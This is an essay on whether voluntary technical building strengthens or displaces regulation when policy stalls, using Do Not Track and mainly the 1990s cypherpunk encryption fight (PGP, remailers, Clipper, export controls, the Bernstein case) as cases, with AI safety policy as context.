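# From regulation to building: how technology-risk communities respond when policy stalls, and what follows

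## Background: what stalled, what was built and how the two can affect each other

People who think a technology is dangerous usually ask a government to control it by passing a law, signing a treaty or writing an agency rule. Many of these requests fail because a legislature blocks the bill, a governor vetoes it, a delegation walks out of the treaty talks, or nobody enforces the rule after it passes. A *stall* is a period when such requests fail. During a stall, some of the people involved may shift their effort to things they can make without a government's consent, such as software, technical standards and voluntary codes for companies. This shift is a *turn to building*.

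Scholars and campaigners disagree about how this building affects the law. It can make binding rules easier to pass, better designed or easier to enforce (*strengthening*). It can also make them weaker, later or less likely (*displacement*). Sometimes a law adopts a practice that began as voluntary (*codification*). The pattern extends well beyond technology. In *Private Governance and Public Authority*, a book on eco-labels and similar schemes, Renckens (2020) observes that private rule-making has thrived where public rules are missing or ineffective.

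### A short example: Do Not Track

When a browser asks for a web page, it sends the site a few lines of technical information. In 2009 technologists suggested adding a line telling the site not to track the user. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010, and officials raised it as a possible alternative to regulation, according to *Do Not Track*, a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The Obama administration left the details to a working group of advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the web's technical standards. The engineers finished their part quickly, but the parties never agreed on what a website had to do when it received the signal. The main advertising trade body left in 2013, and the group ended in January 2019, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers.

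Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who sat in on the talks, told Gizmodo that the threat of federal legislation had brought advertisers into negotiations around 2011 and had then gradually disappeared. On his account, the long negotiation helped the industry create "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process". His first-hand claim that the talks displaced legislation deserves some weight, but it doesn't settle the matter. The talks may have weakened the case for a law, or the advertisers may have stopped bargaining because a law was already becoming less likely. Congress has discussed a general privacy law for decades without passing one, so this legislation might well have failed anyway.

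In 2020 developers produced Global Privacy Control, a signal similar to Do Not Track, as *There's no opting out of universal opt-outs* recounts for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California requires businesses to honour such signals, and IAPP's *Is GPC the new 'do not track'?* describes how the state's attorney general pursued the cosmetics chain Sephora partly for ignoring them. A further Californian law, signed in 2025, requires every browser to offer the signal by 1 January 2027, as Mahoney (2026) explains for the state's privacy agency in *California's Opt Me Out Act*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes the collapse of Do Not Track to a failure "of regulation" rather than of implementation. The engineering had hardly changed in ten years, but Californian businesses could now face legal action for ignoring the signal.

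### Four communities and what they asked for

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who, from the early 1990s, wanted everybody to have strong encryption. Public-key encryption made that practical. Each person has two related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so strangers can write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Governments that were used to reading foreign messages disliked this. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, traces the US response, which included export rules that treated encryption products as munitions and pressure for key escrow, a system that keeps a copy of each key where the authorities can get it. Unlike the other communities, the cypherpunks wanted government to do less,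 and one of the proposals that stalled was the government's own.

People working to prevent biological attacks wanted a stronger treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but has no standing system for checking compliance. Treaty verification is how countries check that others are complying, usually through declarations of relevant sites followed by visits. This is hard in biology because a plant that makes vaccine can also grow a pathogen, using equipment that looks much the same. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol that would have added both declarations and visits to the treaty. After the protocol collapsed, one of the main measures that developed was synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the order and the customer before shipping.

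The rule missing in software was one on liability, or legal responsibility for harm. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes can expect lawsuits, which gives it a reason to test the brakes. Software makers have mostly avoided such lawsuits, largely because their licence terms disclaim responsibility. Liability is even harder to assign for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. The people who look after the code, its maintainers, are often a handful of volunteers. Large companies build products on their work, frequently without a contract or payment, so it is unclear whom an injured customer should sue.

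AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, joined the list in 2023, when many in the field began asking for binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. Federal policy in the United States has stalled even though members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft paired a similar override with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal law could therefore end the stall in Washington but also undo some state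 rules.

| Community | What it wanted from government | The stall | What people built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypherpunks | Freedom to use, publish and export strong encryption; no key escrow | 1993–1999: key escrow won little acceptance, and Congress passed none of the bills to free exports | PGP, a free program for encrypting email (1991); remailers that hide a sender's identity (from 1992) |
| Biosecurity | A verification protocol with declarations and site visits | 2001: the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed | Industry codes for synthesis screening (2009) |
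| Software security | Liability for makers of insecure software | From the early 2000s: Congress enacted none of the proposals | Joint funding and tools for open-source security, including the Core Infrastructure Initiative (2014) and the Open Source Security Foundation (2020) |
| AI safety | Binding safety duties for developers of the most capable models | 2024: California's governor vetoed the bill SB 1047; in September 2026 Congress was still drafting | Safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond (from 2023) |

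The dates don't fit a simple sequence in which policy fails and people then start building. PGP appeared two years before the government announced its key-escrow plan, although a Senate bill had already alarmed PGP's author. The first safety frameworks came out a year before the Californian veto. In biosecurity, by contrast, the industry's codes came eight years after the protocol failed.

### How building can strengthen a later law

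Building most plainly helps regulation by showing that a rule is feasible. On 5 November 2026 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report drawing on the journal *Science*, describes the change as a voluntary norm becoming a firm requirement. Leading DNA companies had by then screened orders for well over a decade, which made it hard to argue that screening was impossible. But their experience shows only that screening is feasible for the companies that volunteered, which are probably the ones for which it costs least.

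Officials can also copy from a voluntary scheme when they write rules. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree safety conditions for experiments that join DNA from different organisms, and US guidelines soon reflected their recommendations, as Vermeer recounts. Private bodies had certified organic produce for some twenty years when the European Union wrote its own legal definition in 1991. For biofuels, the EU set criteria in 2009 and let producers prove compliance through private schemes it had approved. Renckens found that these schemes then copied the EU's criteria almost word for word.

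Building can also change who wants a rule. Meckling and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, argue that support for green industries builds support for later carbon regulation. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, low-carbon companies and their investors make better allies than diplomacy alone can supply, because they are well organised and stand to gain. The argument carries over only in part, because those industries had public money and volunteers rarely do. But something similar seems to happen in DNA synthesis, where a company that pays to screen its orders is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not, and a binding rule removes that disadvantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names industry support for binding requirements as one source of the policy's momentum. Companies that want a rule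 generally also want to help write it, and Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

Building also produces evidence. The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. A scheme that starts early can reveal costs, mistakes and ways of cheating while there is still time to act on them. Even a failed scheme can do this. Do Not Track gave Californian legislators an example of how little a signal accomplishes without a penalty for ignoring it. But someone has to publish the results, and a company running its own voluntary programme has no obligation to publish the embarrassing ones.

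### How building can displace it

The most familiar worry is that the problem starts to look solved. In Stanford GSB (2019), one researcher explains that a firm might do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that it is handling the problem, so that heavier regulation seems unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019), by the same researcher's team, reports experiments that support this, at least where nearly all firms join the scheme. Do Not Track is an extreme case because it offered reassurance without a working scheme. Gizmodo cited a survey in which a quarter of American adults used the setting to protect their privacy, at a time when the great majority of websites ignored it.

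Skilled people may also leave policy work to build tools, and in a small field a few departures matter. Jonathan Mayer, another Princeton computer scientist, spent four years on Do Not Track and later called it "a failed experiment". The size of the loss depends on what the people who leave would otherwise have done, since a good cryptographer may be a poor lobbyist. Building can also attract people who would never have worked on policy, and some of them gain expertise that legislators later want. Records of who left which job would help measure these effects, but few communities keep them.

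A third route is through industry, which can cite the voluntary scheme as a reason not to have a compulsory one. *Private vs. Public Regulation* (Heyes and Maxwell, 2003) reaches a related result in a formal model, where a private label that excludes a public standard increases industry resistance to that standard. The industry's argument can be fair, since a company that has spent money on a scheme has reason to complain if a law then demands something incompatible. The argument becomes displacement when the scheme would not have done what the law was meant to do.

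Finally, weak voluntary practice may become the most that later law requires. By the end of 2013, the Do Not Track negotiators were no longer discussing whether companies could collect data on people who had opted out, only whether they could use it to target advertisements. EFF opposed the resulting compliance document, arguing that its loopholes would let companies keep tracking people while claiming to comply. If Congress had then looked for a ready-made standard, it would have found this one. Giving legislators a text to copy is an advantage of building when the text is good, but a drawback when advertisers could veto it. Competition between schemes can also weaken standards, because a scheme that needs members has a reason to require less of them.

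Displacement need not be a loss. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper on self-regulation and boycotts, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but brings delay. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* allows that crowding out a law may leave people better off if the firms' efforts are genuine. A voluntary scheme that provides the same protection as a law, sooner and more cheaply, is a good outcome, but it is hard to know whether a scheme does this.

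### Questions to put to each history

Only some of the people who built things when policy stalled had worked on policy first. Forestry gives a clear example of a move from policy to building. Advocates of certifying sustainably harvested timber first tried an intergovernmental body, but timber-exporting governments killed the proposal and the effort went private, according to a history that *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (Grabs, Auld and Cashore, 2020) takes from the sociologist Tim Bartley. The block can be dated, and the goal stayed the same when the route changed. Many cypherpunks, by contrast, had been writing code all along, and the stall may have changed their motives or audience more than their occupation. In biosecurity, the diplomats who negotiated the protocol and the staff of the companies that wrote the screening codes were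 mostly different people.

The tool that gets built may not address the same harm as the stalled rule. The verification protocol was aimed at governments running secret weapons programmes. Synthesis screening is mainly meant to stop customers from obtaining DNA they should not have, and a state with its own laboratories has little need to order from a commercial supplier. Even if screening succeeded completely, most of the problem the protocol was meant to solve would remain. The same mismatch may exist in software, where better-funded maintainers do nothing for the customers of a company that ships careless proprietary code.

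Lawmakers can later adopt a tool, ignore it or fight it, and a single legislature can treat different tools differently. The EU regulated private schemes for organic food and biofuels but, in the period Renckens studied, did not regulate those for fair trade and fisheries. Adoption can also be partial. The American DNA policy of November 2026 binds researchers with federal grants, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that covering the rest is up to Congress.

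Laws also pass because of accidents, elections, trade disputes and wars, so a voluntary scheme that exists at the time may get undue credit. Hopkins attributes progress on DNA screening to security incidents and a rare agreement between the parties, as well as to industry support. Renckens explains the EU's choices by whether regulation would benefit European producers and whether competing private schemes had fragmented the market. Biologists called for voluntary restraint over gene-splicing in the 1970s and over heritable changes to human embryos in the 2010s. Scientists everywhere observed the first moratorium, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite the second call. Vermeer attributes much of the difference between these two voluntary efforts to whether the scientific community agreed on the norm.

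Three histories cannot prove that building causes either strengthening or displacement, because we cannot observe the 1990s without PGP or the 2010s without screening codes. The sample is also skewed toward communities that built something lasting, since those that gave up, or that kept lobbying and won, left no tools to write about. Nor are the cases independent, since all three depend heavily on American politics, and open-source developers wrote much of the encryption software in question. There are at least half a dozen plausible explanations, and several will fit the three cases equally well. More cases would not necessarily solve this problem. Grabs and colleagues reviewed the large literature on private regulation and found that scholars drew widely different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which actors and time spans they considered.

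A close history can still establish the order of events, which sometimes rules out a cause, and turn up documents in which a legislator cites a voluntary standard or a lobbyist uses one to argue against a bill. It can also refute any claim that voluntary action always helps or always hurts, since one clear counterexample is enough. Applying the results to AI takes a further step. Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and judged none of them a perfect analogue, partly because controls work far better on physical things such as fissile material than on knowledge and code.

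## Cypherpunks and the fight over encryption, 1991–2000

The encryption dispute is the earliest of the three histories, and its first tool came before most of the fighting. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and veteran of the anti-nuclear movement, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He had wanted to put public-key encryption on personal computers since the late 1970s. According to *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022), he decided to publish because of a draft surveillance bill that pressed communications companies to give the government access to the contents of messages. Zimmermann had once considered charging for PGP, but now he wanted as many people as possible to have it before Congress could ban it. He missed five mortgage payments while he finished the program. A friend posted it on the internet, and people overseas had copies the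 next day.

In the spring of 1992 Timothy May, who had retired from the chip maker Intel, and Eric Hughes, a mathematician, talked for three days about why so little academic cryptography became usable software. RSA, the best-known public-key method, was about fifteen years old but still barely available to ordinary computer users. May told this story in *Goals and Ideology*, a section of the Cyphernomicon, the long guide he wrote for the group in 1994. They held the group's first meeting in September 1992, the same week that a much better version of PGP appeared. Jude Milhon, a hacker and writer, jokingly called them "cypherpunks", and the group adopted the name for its mailing list. Over the next six years at least a thousand people sent the list some 98,000 messages, most of them written by about 200 people.

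May supplied much of the ideology. His *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, drafted in 1988, predicted that untraceable messages and payments would take away much of a government's power to tax and regulate. He admitted that the same tools would help people sell stolen secrets and might even support markets for assassination, but he thought the change was unstoppable. Many members wanted far less. Phil Karn, an engineer, wrote in 1992 that the anarchist ideas made him uncomfortable and that he simply wanted privacy from everyone, especially the government. The list also included Republicans and socialists. Nearly all of them thought governments should leave cryptography alone, but they agreed on little else.

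In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals to the world. He argued that governments and companies gain from passing on what they know about people, so nobody should expect them to protect privacy out of kindness. In his view, people who want privacy have to build systems that reveal less, and someone has to write the software. This was the reasoning behind the slogan "Cypherpunks write code".

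As a political strategy, this depended on published code being harder to undo than a law. A campaigner for a privacy law has to persuade a majority, and a later majority can repeal it. A programmer can publish good encryption without permission, and once copies have spread across many countries, no single government can recall them. John Gilmore, another founder, had told a conference in 1991 that he wanted a guarantee of privacy "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". Members read the word "code" loosely. Sandy Sandfort, a regular on the list, took it to mean "unilateral effective action as an individual", which for him could include opening an offshore digital bank or searching the rubbish of a company that made encryption chips for the government. Admirers of the slogan tend to skip Hughes's qualification in the manifesto that widespread privacy had to be part of "a social contract",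 since one person's encryption does little good if nobody else will use it.

### How PGP and remailers protect a message

PGP combines public-key encryption, which works between strangers but is slow, with faster conventional encryption. Suppose Ana writes to Ben. Her copy of PGP computes a short fingerprint of the message and scrambles it with her private key to produce a digital signature. The program then generates a random key for this one message and uses it to encrypt the text and signature with a conventional cipher. Finally, it encrypts the random key with Ben's public key and sends him the encrypted message and key.

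Ben's program uses his private key to recover the random key, then decrypts the message with it. The program also unscrambles the signature with Ana's public key and compares the result with a fingerprint it computes from the decrypted message. If the two match, nobody has altered the text, and it came from someone holding Ana's private key. An eavesdropper who records everything still has to break one of the ciphers or steal a key to read the message.

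All this assumes that Ben has the right public key. An impostor could publish one under Ana's name, so PGP lets users sign each other's keys, and Ben can accept a key because people he trusts have signed it. This avoided a central registry that a government could pressure, but it left ordinary users with a chore that most never took up.

PGP hides the contents of an email but leaves the addresses readable, and sometimes the sensitive part is that two people are in touch. An anonymous remailer helps hide that connection. The sender encrypts the message and the final address with the remailer's public key. The remailer decrypts them, deletes the lines that identify the sender and forwards the message.

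The operator of a single remailer can still see both ends, so a careful sender chains several. She wraps the message in layers, like nested envelopes, for remailers A, B and C. A's operator can see who she is and that the message goes to B. B's operator sees only A and C, and C's sees only B and the recipient. To connect sender and recipient, an investigator would need help or records from all three operators, or would have to watch the traffic closely enough to notice that a message of a certain size entered A just before a similar one left C.

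The cryptographer David Chaum had described a defence against this kind of watching in 1981. His "mixes" make messages the same size, collect them in batches and send them out in a different order. The Cyphernomicon calls the early remailers quick but incomplete versions of Chaum's design.

Penet, the most popular anonymity service of the period, kept a table that matched pseudonyms to real addresses so that people could reply. It therefore had much more information to hand over than a chain of remailers that kept no such table. Johan Helsingius ran the service from Finland. In 1995 Finnish police obtained one user's address from him after a complaint by the Church of Scientology, and he closed the service in 1996.

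### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, five weeks after the date on Hughes's manifesto, the White House announced the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it to go inside telephones. The chip offered much stronger encryption than most people had at the time, but it also included a way for the police to decrypt calls, called key escrow.

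1. During manufacture, each chip receives a serial number and its own secret key. Officials divide the secret key into two parts and give one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither part is any use alone.
2. When two people make a secure call, their telephones agree on a fresh key for that call and encrypt the voices with it.
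3. Each chip also transmits a small block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, which it has locked with its own secret key.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap record the call, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their parts of that chip's key.
5. The two parts together give the chip's secret key, which unlocks the call's key and therefore the conversation.

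The scheme was voluntary, which was odd for a device meant to help catch criminals, since they could buy something else. Opponents suspected that a ban on the alternatives would follow. The NSA also kept the cipher secret, so outside experts couldn't check it in the usual way. A column in Communications of the ACM (1993), a magazine for computer scientists, complained that officials had evaded questions about exactly who would have access to the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating its escrow.

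The public didn't like Clipper either. When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard, it received more than 300, and only two were favourable. An activist group collected over 40,000 signatures against it by email. May's guide reported a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds put protecting privacy ahead of police powers. The government still adopted Clipper for its own use in February 1994, but few private customers bought the telephones.

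Officials then tried escrow in software, and from 1996 they promoted "key recovery", in which companies or other private bodies would hold the spare keys. Critics numbered these plans like software releases, and in October 1996 the newsletter Cu Digest (1996) carried an item about "Clipper 3.1.1".

### Export controls and Bernstein v. United States

Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but most encryption software counted as a munition, so sending it abroad required a State Department licence. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, and the maximum penalty for exporting without a licence was ten years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. Customs officials questioned Zimmermann about PGP in February 1993, and prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation in early 1996 without charging him.

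The government made an exception for commercial software. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, it quickly approved products with keys only 40 bits long, which people called "export-grade". A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to try, so a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10^26 times as many. Netscape, the leading browser maker, shipped a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else.

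In July 1995 Hal Finney, a cypherpunk who ran one of the first remailers, published a message encrypted with the weak version and challenged people to break it. Damien Doligez, a young researcher in France, broke it in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines. The limits then rose in stages.

| From | Key length firms could export without a licence for each sale | Main conditions |
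|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | A quick review |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | For two years, and only for firms that promised to build in key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits; longer for some users, such as banks and insurers | A one-time review, with no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length for retail products | A one-time review, and no exports to seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism |

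In November 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which normally controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The change took effect in December. Exporters of strong encryption still needed licences, and the Justice Department gained a say in licensing decisions. As before, anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but emailing the same code required a licence.

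Daniel Bernstein had been challenging this system since he was a graduate student at Berkeley. He had written an encryption program and a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish them. He sued in February 1995 with the backing of EFF, which Gilmore had co-founded. His lawyers argued that scientists communicate through source code, the form of a program that people can read, and that the First Amendment forbids officials from requiring a licence to speak. They also listed everyday things that depend on cryptography, such as cash machines and medical records.

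Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with Bernstein in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December she held the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional. By then the Commerce Department was taking over licensing, so Bernstein had to challenge its rules as well. He won again in August 1997, and an appeals court upheld that decision two to one in May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. It also observed that strong encryption might let people "reclaim some portion of the privacy we have lost". But the ruling covered only source code that scientists use to express ideas, not finished products.

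On 30 September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The new export rule took effect on 14 January 2000, before the larger panel could decide, and the case went back to the trial court. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may license the publication of encryption code.

### Why the controls ended

To many cypherpunks, the obvious explanation was that the code was already out and rules couldn't put it back. There is some truth to this. Thousands of Americans were probably using PGP by early 1993, and nobody could count the copies abroad. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program without breaking the export rules. Code could also embarrass officials. In July 1998 EFF announced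 that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, just as 56 bits was becoming the government's compromise.

The export controls still had much of their intended effect, even though PGP had been circulating for more than eight years when they ended. They were never likely to stop a determined user from getting PGP. They mainly affected ordinary products, where they greatly weakened the built-in encryption that most people rely on. In the late 1990s, about 95 per cent of encrypted web connections still used export-strength public keys of 512 bits, which a well-funded attacker could break.

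The timing fits the court cases better. The White House announced the liberalisation on 16 September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. The details of the new rule also fit. It let people post publicly available source code on the internet if they emailed the government its location, which is close to what Bernstein had asked for. Officials probably preferred granting this to risking a permanent defeat. But judges in Washington and Ohio had ruled for the government in similar cases brought by Karn and Peter Junger, a law professor on the cypherpunk list. The court cases can also hardly explain the commercial half of the rule, since even the withdrawn opinion would have let the government go on licensing Netscape's browser.

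For that half, business pressure is a better explanation. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer companies, estimated that the controls could cost American industry up to $60 billion by 2000. The group stood to gain from looser controls, and online commerce grew while they were in force, with Amazon's revenue rising from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. The forecast still influenced Congress. By 1999 the SAFE Act, a bill to free encryption exports, had more than 250 co-sponsors in the 435-seat House, although the committees responsible for defence and intelligence tried to rewrite it to do the opposite. It never became law, but its majority of co-sponsors gave the administration a reason to settle on its own terms. Software firms also offered something in return. A Microsoft lawyer told Congress in 1997 that companies able to sell in mass volume would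 be in a position to help law enforcement. People still dispute how that bargain affected privacy.

The companies' best argument was that foreign customers could buy elsewhere. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates, which by then owned PGP, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The count didn't measure sales, and American firms still dominated browsers and operating systems. Washington had also had some success in persuading other governments to adopt controls. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits. But the agreement left each government to apply it, and within six months Germany had declared its support for the free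 use of strong encryption. If the United States had kept its rules while allies relaxed theirs, American firms would have lost sales and the NSA would have gained less and less.

These explanations depend on one another. Judging by the content of the rule, litigation helped win the freedom to publish source code, while pressure from industry and its foreign rivals helped win the freedom to sell. Code in circulation contributed indirectly by showing Congress and the courts that strong encryption was available and that the permitted kind was weak. Some of the foreign products also drew on that code. Officials had also begun to look for other ways to read encrypted material. The announcement of September 1999 came with a request for $80 million for an FBI centre to deal with encrypted evidence, and the NSA was investing heavily in breaking the encryption that people used.

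### Builders first, campaigners second

The cypherpunks' mailing list was already seven months old when the White House announced Clipper, and its members were not reacting to stalled regulation. This contradicts a popular version of the history, in which activists gave up on politics and wrote software instead. The group also had few lobbyists who could have made that switch. Among forty of the most active or influential members, 35 were technologists, 23 of whom worked on cryptography, and a few others were lawyers. Zimmermann comes closest to the popular version because he had spent years in the anti-nuclear campaign before PGP, but that was a different cause, and he hadn't abandoned it for lack of a treaty.

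If anything, the cypherpunks moved from building toward policy. In May 1994, Hughes (1994) told the list in *Popular opposition doesn't mean privacy is lost* that he had not meant to get involved in political issues when the group began. "Clipper changed that", he wrote. He wanted members to keep writing and deploying code, and also to do enough political work to keep deployment possible. He saw no contradiction, provided they remembered that the two activities have different manners and that political work required them to be diplomatic. The threat of a new rule therefore drew these builders into policy. This makes them a poor precedent for AI safety, where many of the builders had wanted more regulation.

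By the spring of 1996 the list was full of posts about legislation. Its archive, the *Cypherpunks Date Index for 1996 03* (1996), has statements from three advocacy groups on the encryption bills and a letter from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier supporting Senator Patrick Leahy, a sponsor. It also has threads such as "Leahy bill nightmare scenario?", because his bill would have made it a crime to use encryption to obstruct an investigation, and remailer operators feared prosecution. Some members valued politics mainly as a delaying tactic to give the programmers more time.

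In March 1996 Hughes wrote a message called "Kid Gloves or Megaphones", whose immediate subject was whether a person receiving a payment in electronic cash should be able to stay anonymous. Bitcoin Magazine's *Cypherpunks (Don't Just) Write Code* reprints part of it. "Code alone doesn't cut it", he wrote, "not code widely distributed, not even code widely used." Without a public consensus that people may use their own cryptography, he expected legislatures to outlaw it and the public to disapprove, until only marginal people used it. This corrected the slogan he had made famous, although it followed from his earlier remark about a social contract.

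Not everyone accepted the correction. Stewart (1996), in *Re: Kid Gloves or Megaphones*, thought a public debate might be unnecessary, because anonymous payment could be "a done deal once the technology's out there". May (1996), in a reply of the same title, agreed with Hughes that cypherpunks shouldn't sanitise what their tools made possible. May was answering Finney, who had admitted that running a remailer showed him more of the "seamy side of anonymity" than most people saw. May thought people could refuse to deal with anonymous strangers, and he preferred making that choice himself to having a government make it for him.

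Electronic cash was an early test, and the result supported Hughes. Chaum's company, DigiCash, had working technology and a Missouri bank that offered it, but few shops or customers wanted it, and the company went bankrupt in 1998. The export fight also supports him. The software had been free to copy since 1991, but it took a lawsuit, a lobby and a federal regulation before it could become a normal part of commercial products. Stewart's position holds up better for PGP, because no later decision in Washington could have taken it away from people who already had it.

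The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Benjamin Sobel made a broader objection in *No Mods, No Masters* (2025), where they call the dream of a digital world beyond both state authority and human control "a mirage". The paper is mainly about content moderation, which they see as a way of settling disputes. They argue that any online community that grows large enough has disputes, and that only a bureaucracy can settle them in bulk, so people who leave one set of rules end up writing another. They compare this to how unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved the shape of a crab.

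The argument has less force against PGP than against the rest of the cypherpunk programme. Two people can exchange encrypted messages without a third party to enforce rules between them. But the freedom to publish PGP's successors depended on a constitution, a court willing to apply it and, after January 2000, a paragraph in the export regulations, all of which only a state can supply. Remailers needed operators to decide how to handle harassment and spam.

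The mailing list had no moderators and, in May's account, no policy. In November 1996 Gilmore, whose computer hosted it, removed a member for persistent abuse, and many subscribers accused him of censorship. A trial of moderation early the next year caused more anger. Gilmore stopped hosting the list in February 1997, and the members who stayed moved to several linked servers, so that no one person could remove anyone.

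## Encryption, privacy and the law after export controls ended, 2000–2026

From January 2000 Americans could publish strong encryption and sell it abroad with little trouble, but only some kinds of encryption spread. Online shops and banks quickly adopted SSL, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. In 2004 the big card networks added a private rule that any business taking cards must encrypt card numbers before sending them across the internet. Email encryption remained rare. In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, Christian Stransky and colleagues (2022) found that senders had encrypted 0.06 per cent of about 81 million emails from a German university, going back to 1994.

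PGP was hard to use. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked twelve people who already used email to imagine they were volunteers in a political campaign and to send the candidate's travel plans to the rest of the team, signed and encrypted. The participants had 90 minutes and a version of PGP with a graphical interface. Four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the plans unencrypted by mistake, and seven at some point encrypted the message with their own public key, so their teammates couldn't read it. That last mistake makes sense if you think of a key as something that both locks and unlocks a door.

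Encrypted email remained hard to use even with better software. In 2015 Scott Ruoti and colleagues gave ten pairs of people up to an hour to exchange encrypted email with Mailvelope, a PGP program that works inside a web browser, and only one pair succeeded. Attitudes also affected whether people used encryption. Shirley Gaw, Edward Felten and Patricia Fernandez-Kelly interviewed employees of an activist organisation for *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia* (2006) and found that some regarded people who encrypted everything as paranoid.

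Those with the money to fix this had little reason to. A shop that encrypts payments loses less to fraud, and its customers don't have to do anything. But an email company that cannot read its users' messages has trouble filtering spam or searching old mail, and it cannot use the text to choose advertisements, as Google did with Gmail until 2017.

### The privacy law that did not pass

The United States has privacy laws for particular subjects, such as health records and children's data, but Congress has never passed a general one. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed commercial websites and found that more than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent told visitors anything about what they did with it. Companies responded with voluntary programmes such as TRUSTe, which let a website display a seal if its privacy policy met certain standards. In 1999 the Commission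 told Congress that these efforts deserved more time. A new survey then found that only a fifth of sites followed all four of the Commission's basic privacy principles even in part, and in May 2000 the Commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. In October 2001 a new chairman dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws instead.

This looks like displacement, at least for a year or two, because the officials gave the voluntary programmes as their reason for waiting. Displacement doesn't explain the next twenty-five years. In 2022 a general privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached a vote of the full House, partly because of a dispute over whether it should override state laws. The seals were also weaker than they looked. In 2014 the Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual check more than a thousand times.

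### Did the campaign trade privacy for encryption?

Some people in the privacy movement think the encryption campaign itself came at the expense of privacy. Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a speech to security researchers, Whittaker (2024) argued that the legacy of the 1990s fight was "to trade privacy for encryption".

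Her argument starts with commerce. The Clinton administration wanted American firms to dominate a commercial internet, and shoppers would not type in card numbers without encryption. In 1997 the administration published a framework for electronic commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on what companies could record about people. Publicly funded networks and paid subscriptions were also under discussion, and the government's own advisers had warned about the harm to privacy. Two years later the White House freed strong encryption from export controls. Companies could then decide where to use it, and they used it to protect sales but did not build PGP into ordinary email.

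Whittaker then argues that this also suited the government, because companies were collecting more about people than any agency could legally have gathered, and officials could quietly ask for that data instead of fighting in public over access to encryption. She draws on the sociologist Karina Rider, who found that technology companies made Congress roughly this offer in the 1990s. Whittaker admits she has "no hard proof" that officials gave up the export controls for this reason. She blames the campaigners for trusting the market while treating government as the only threat to people's rights.

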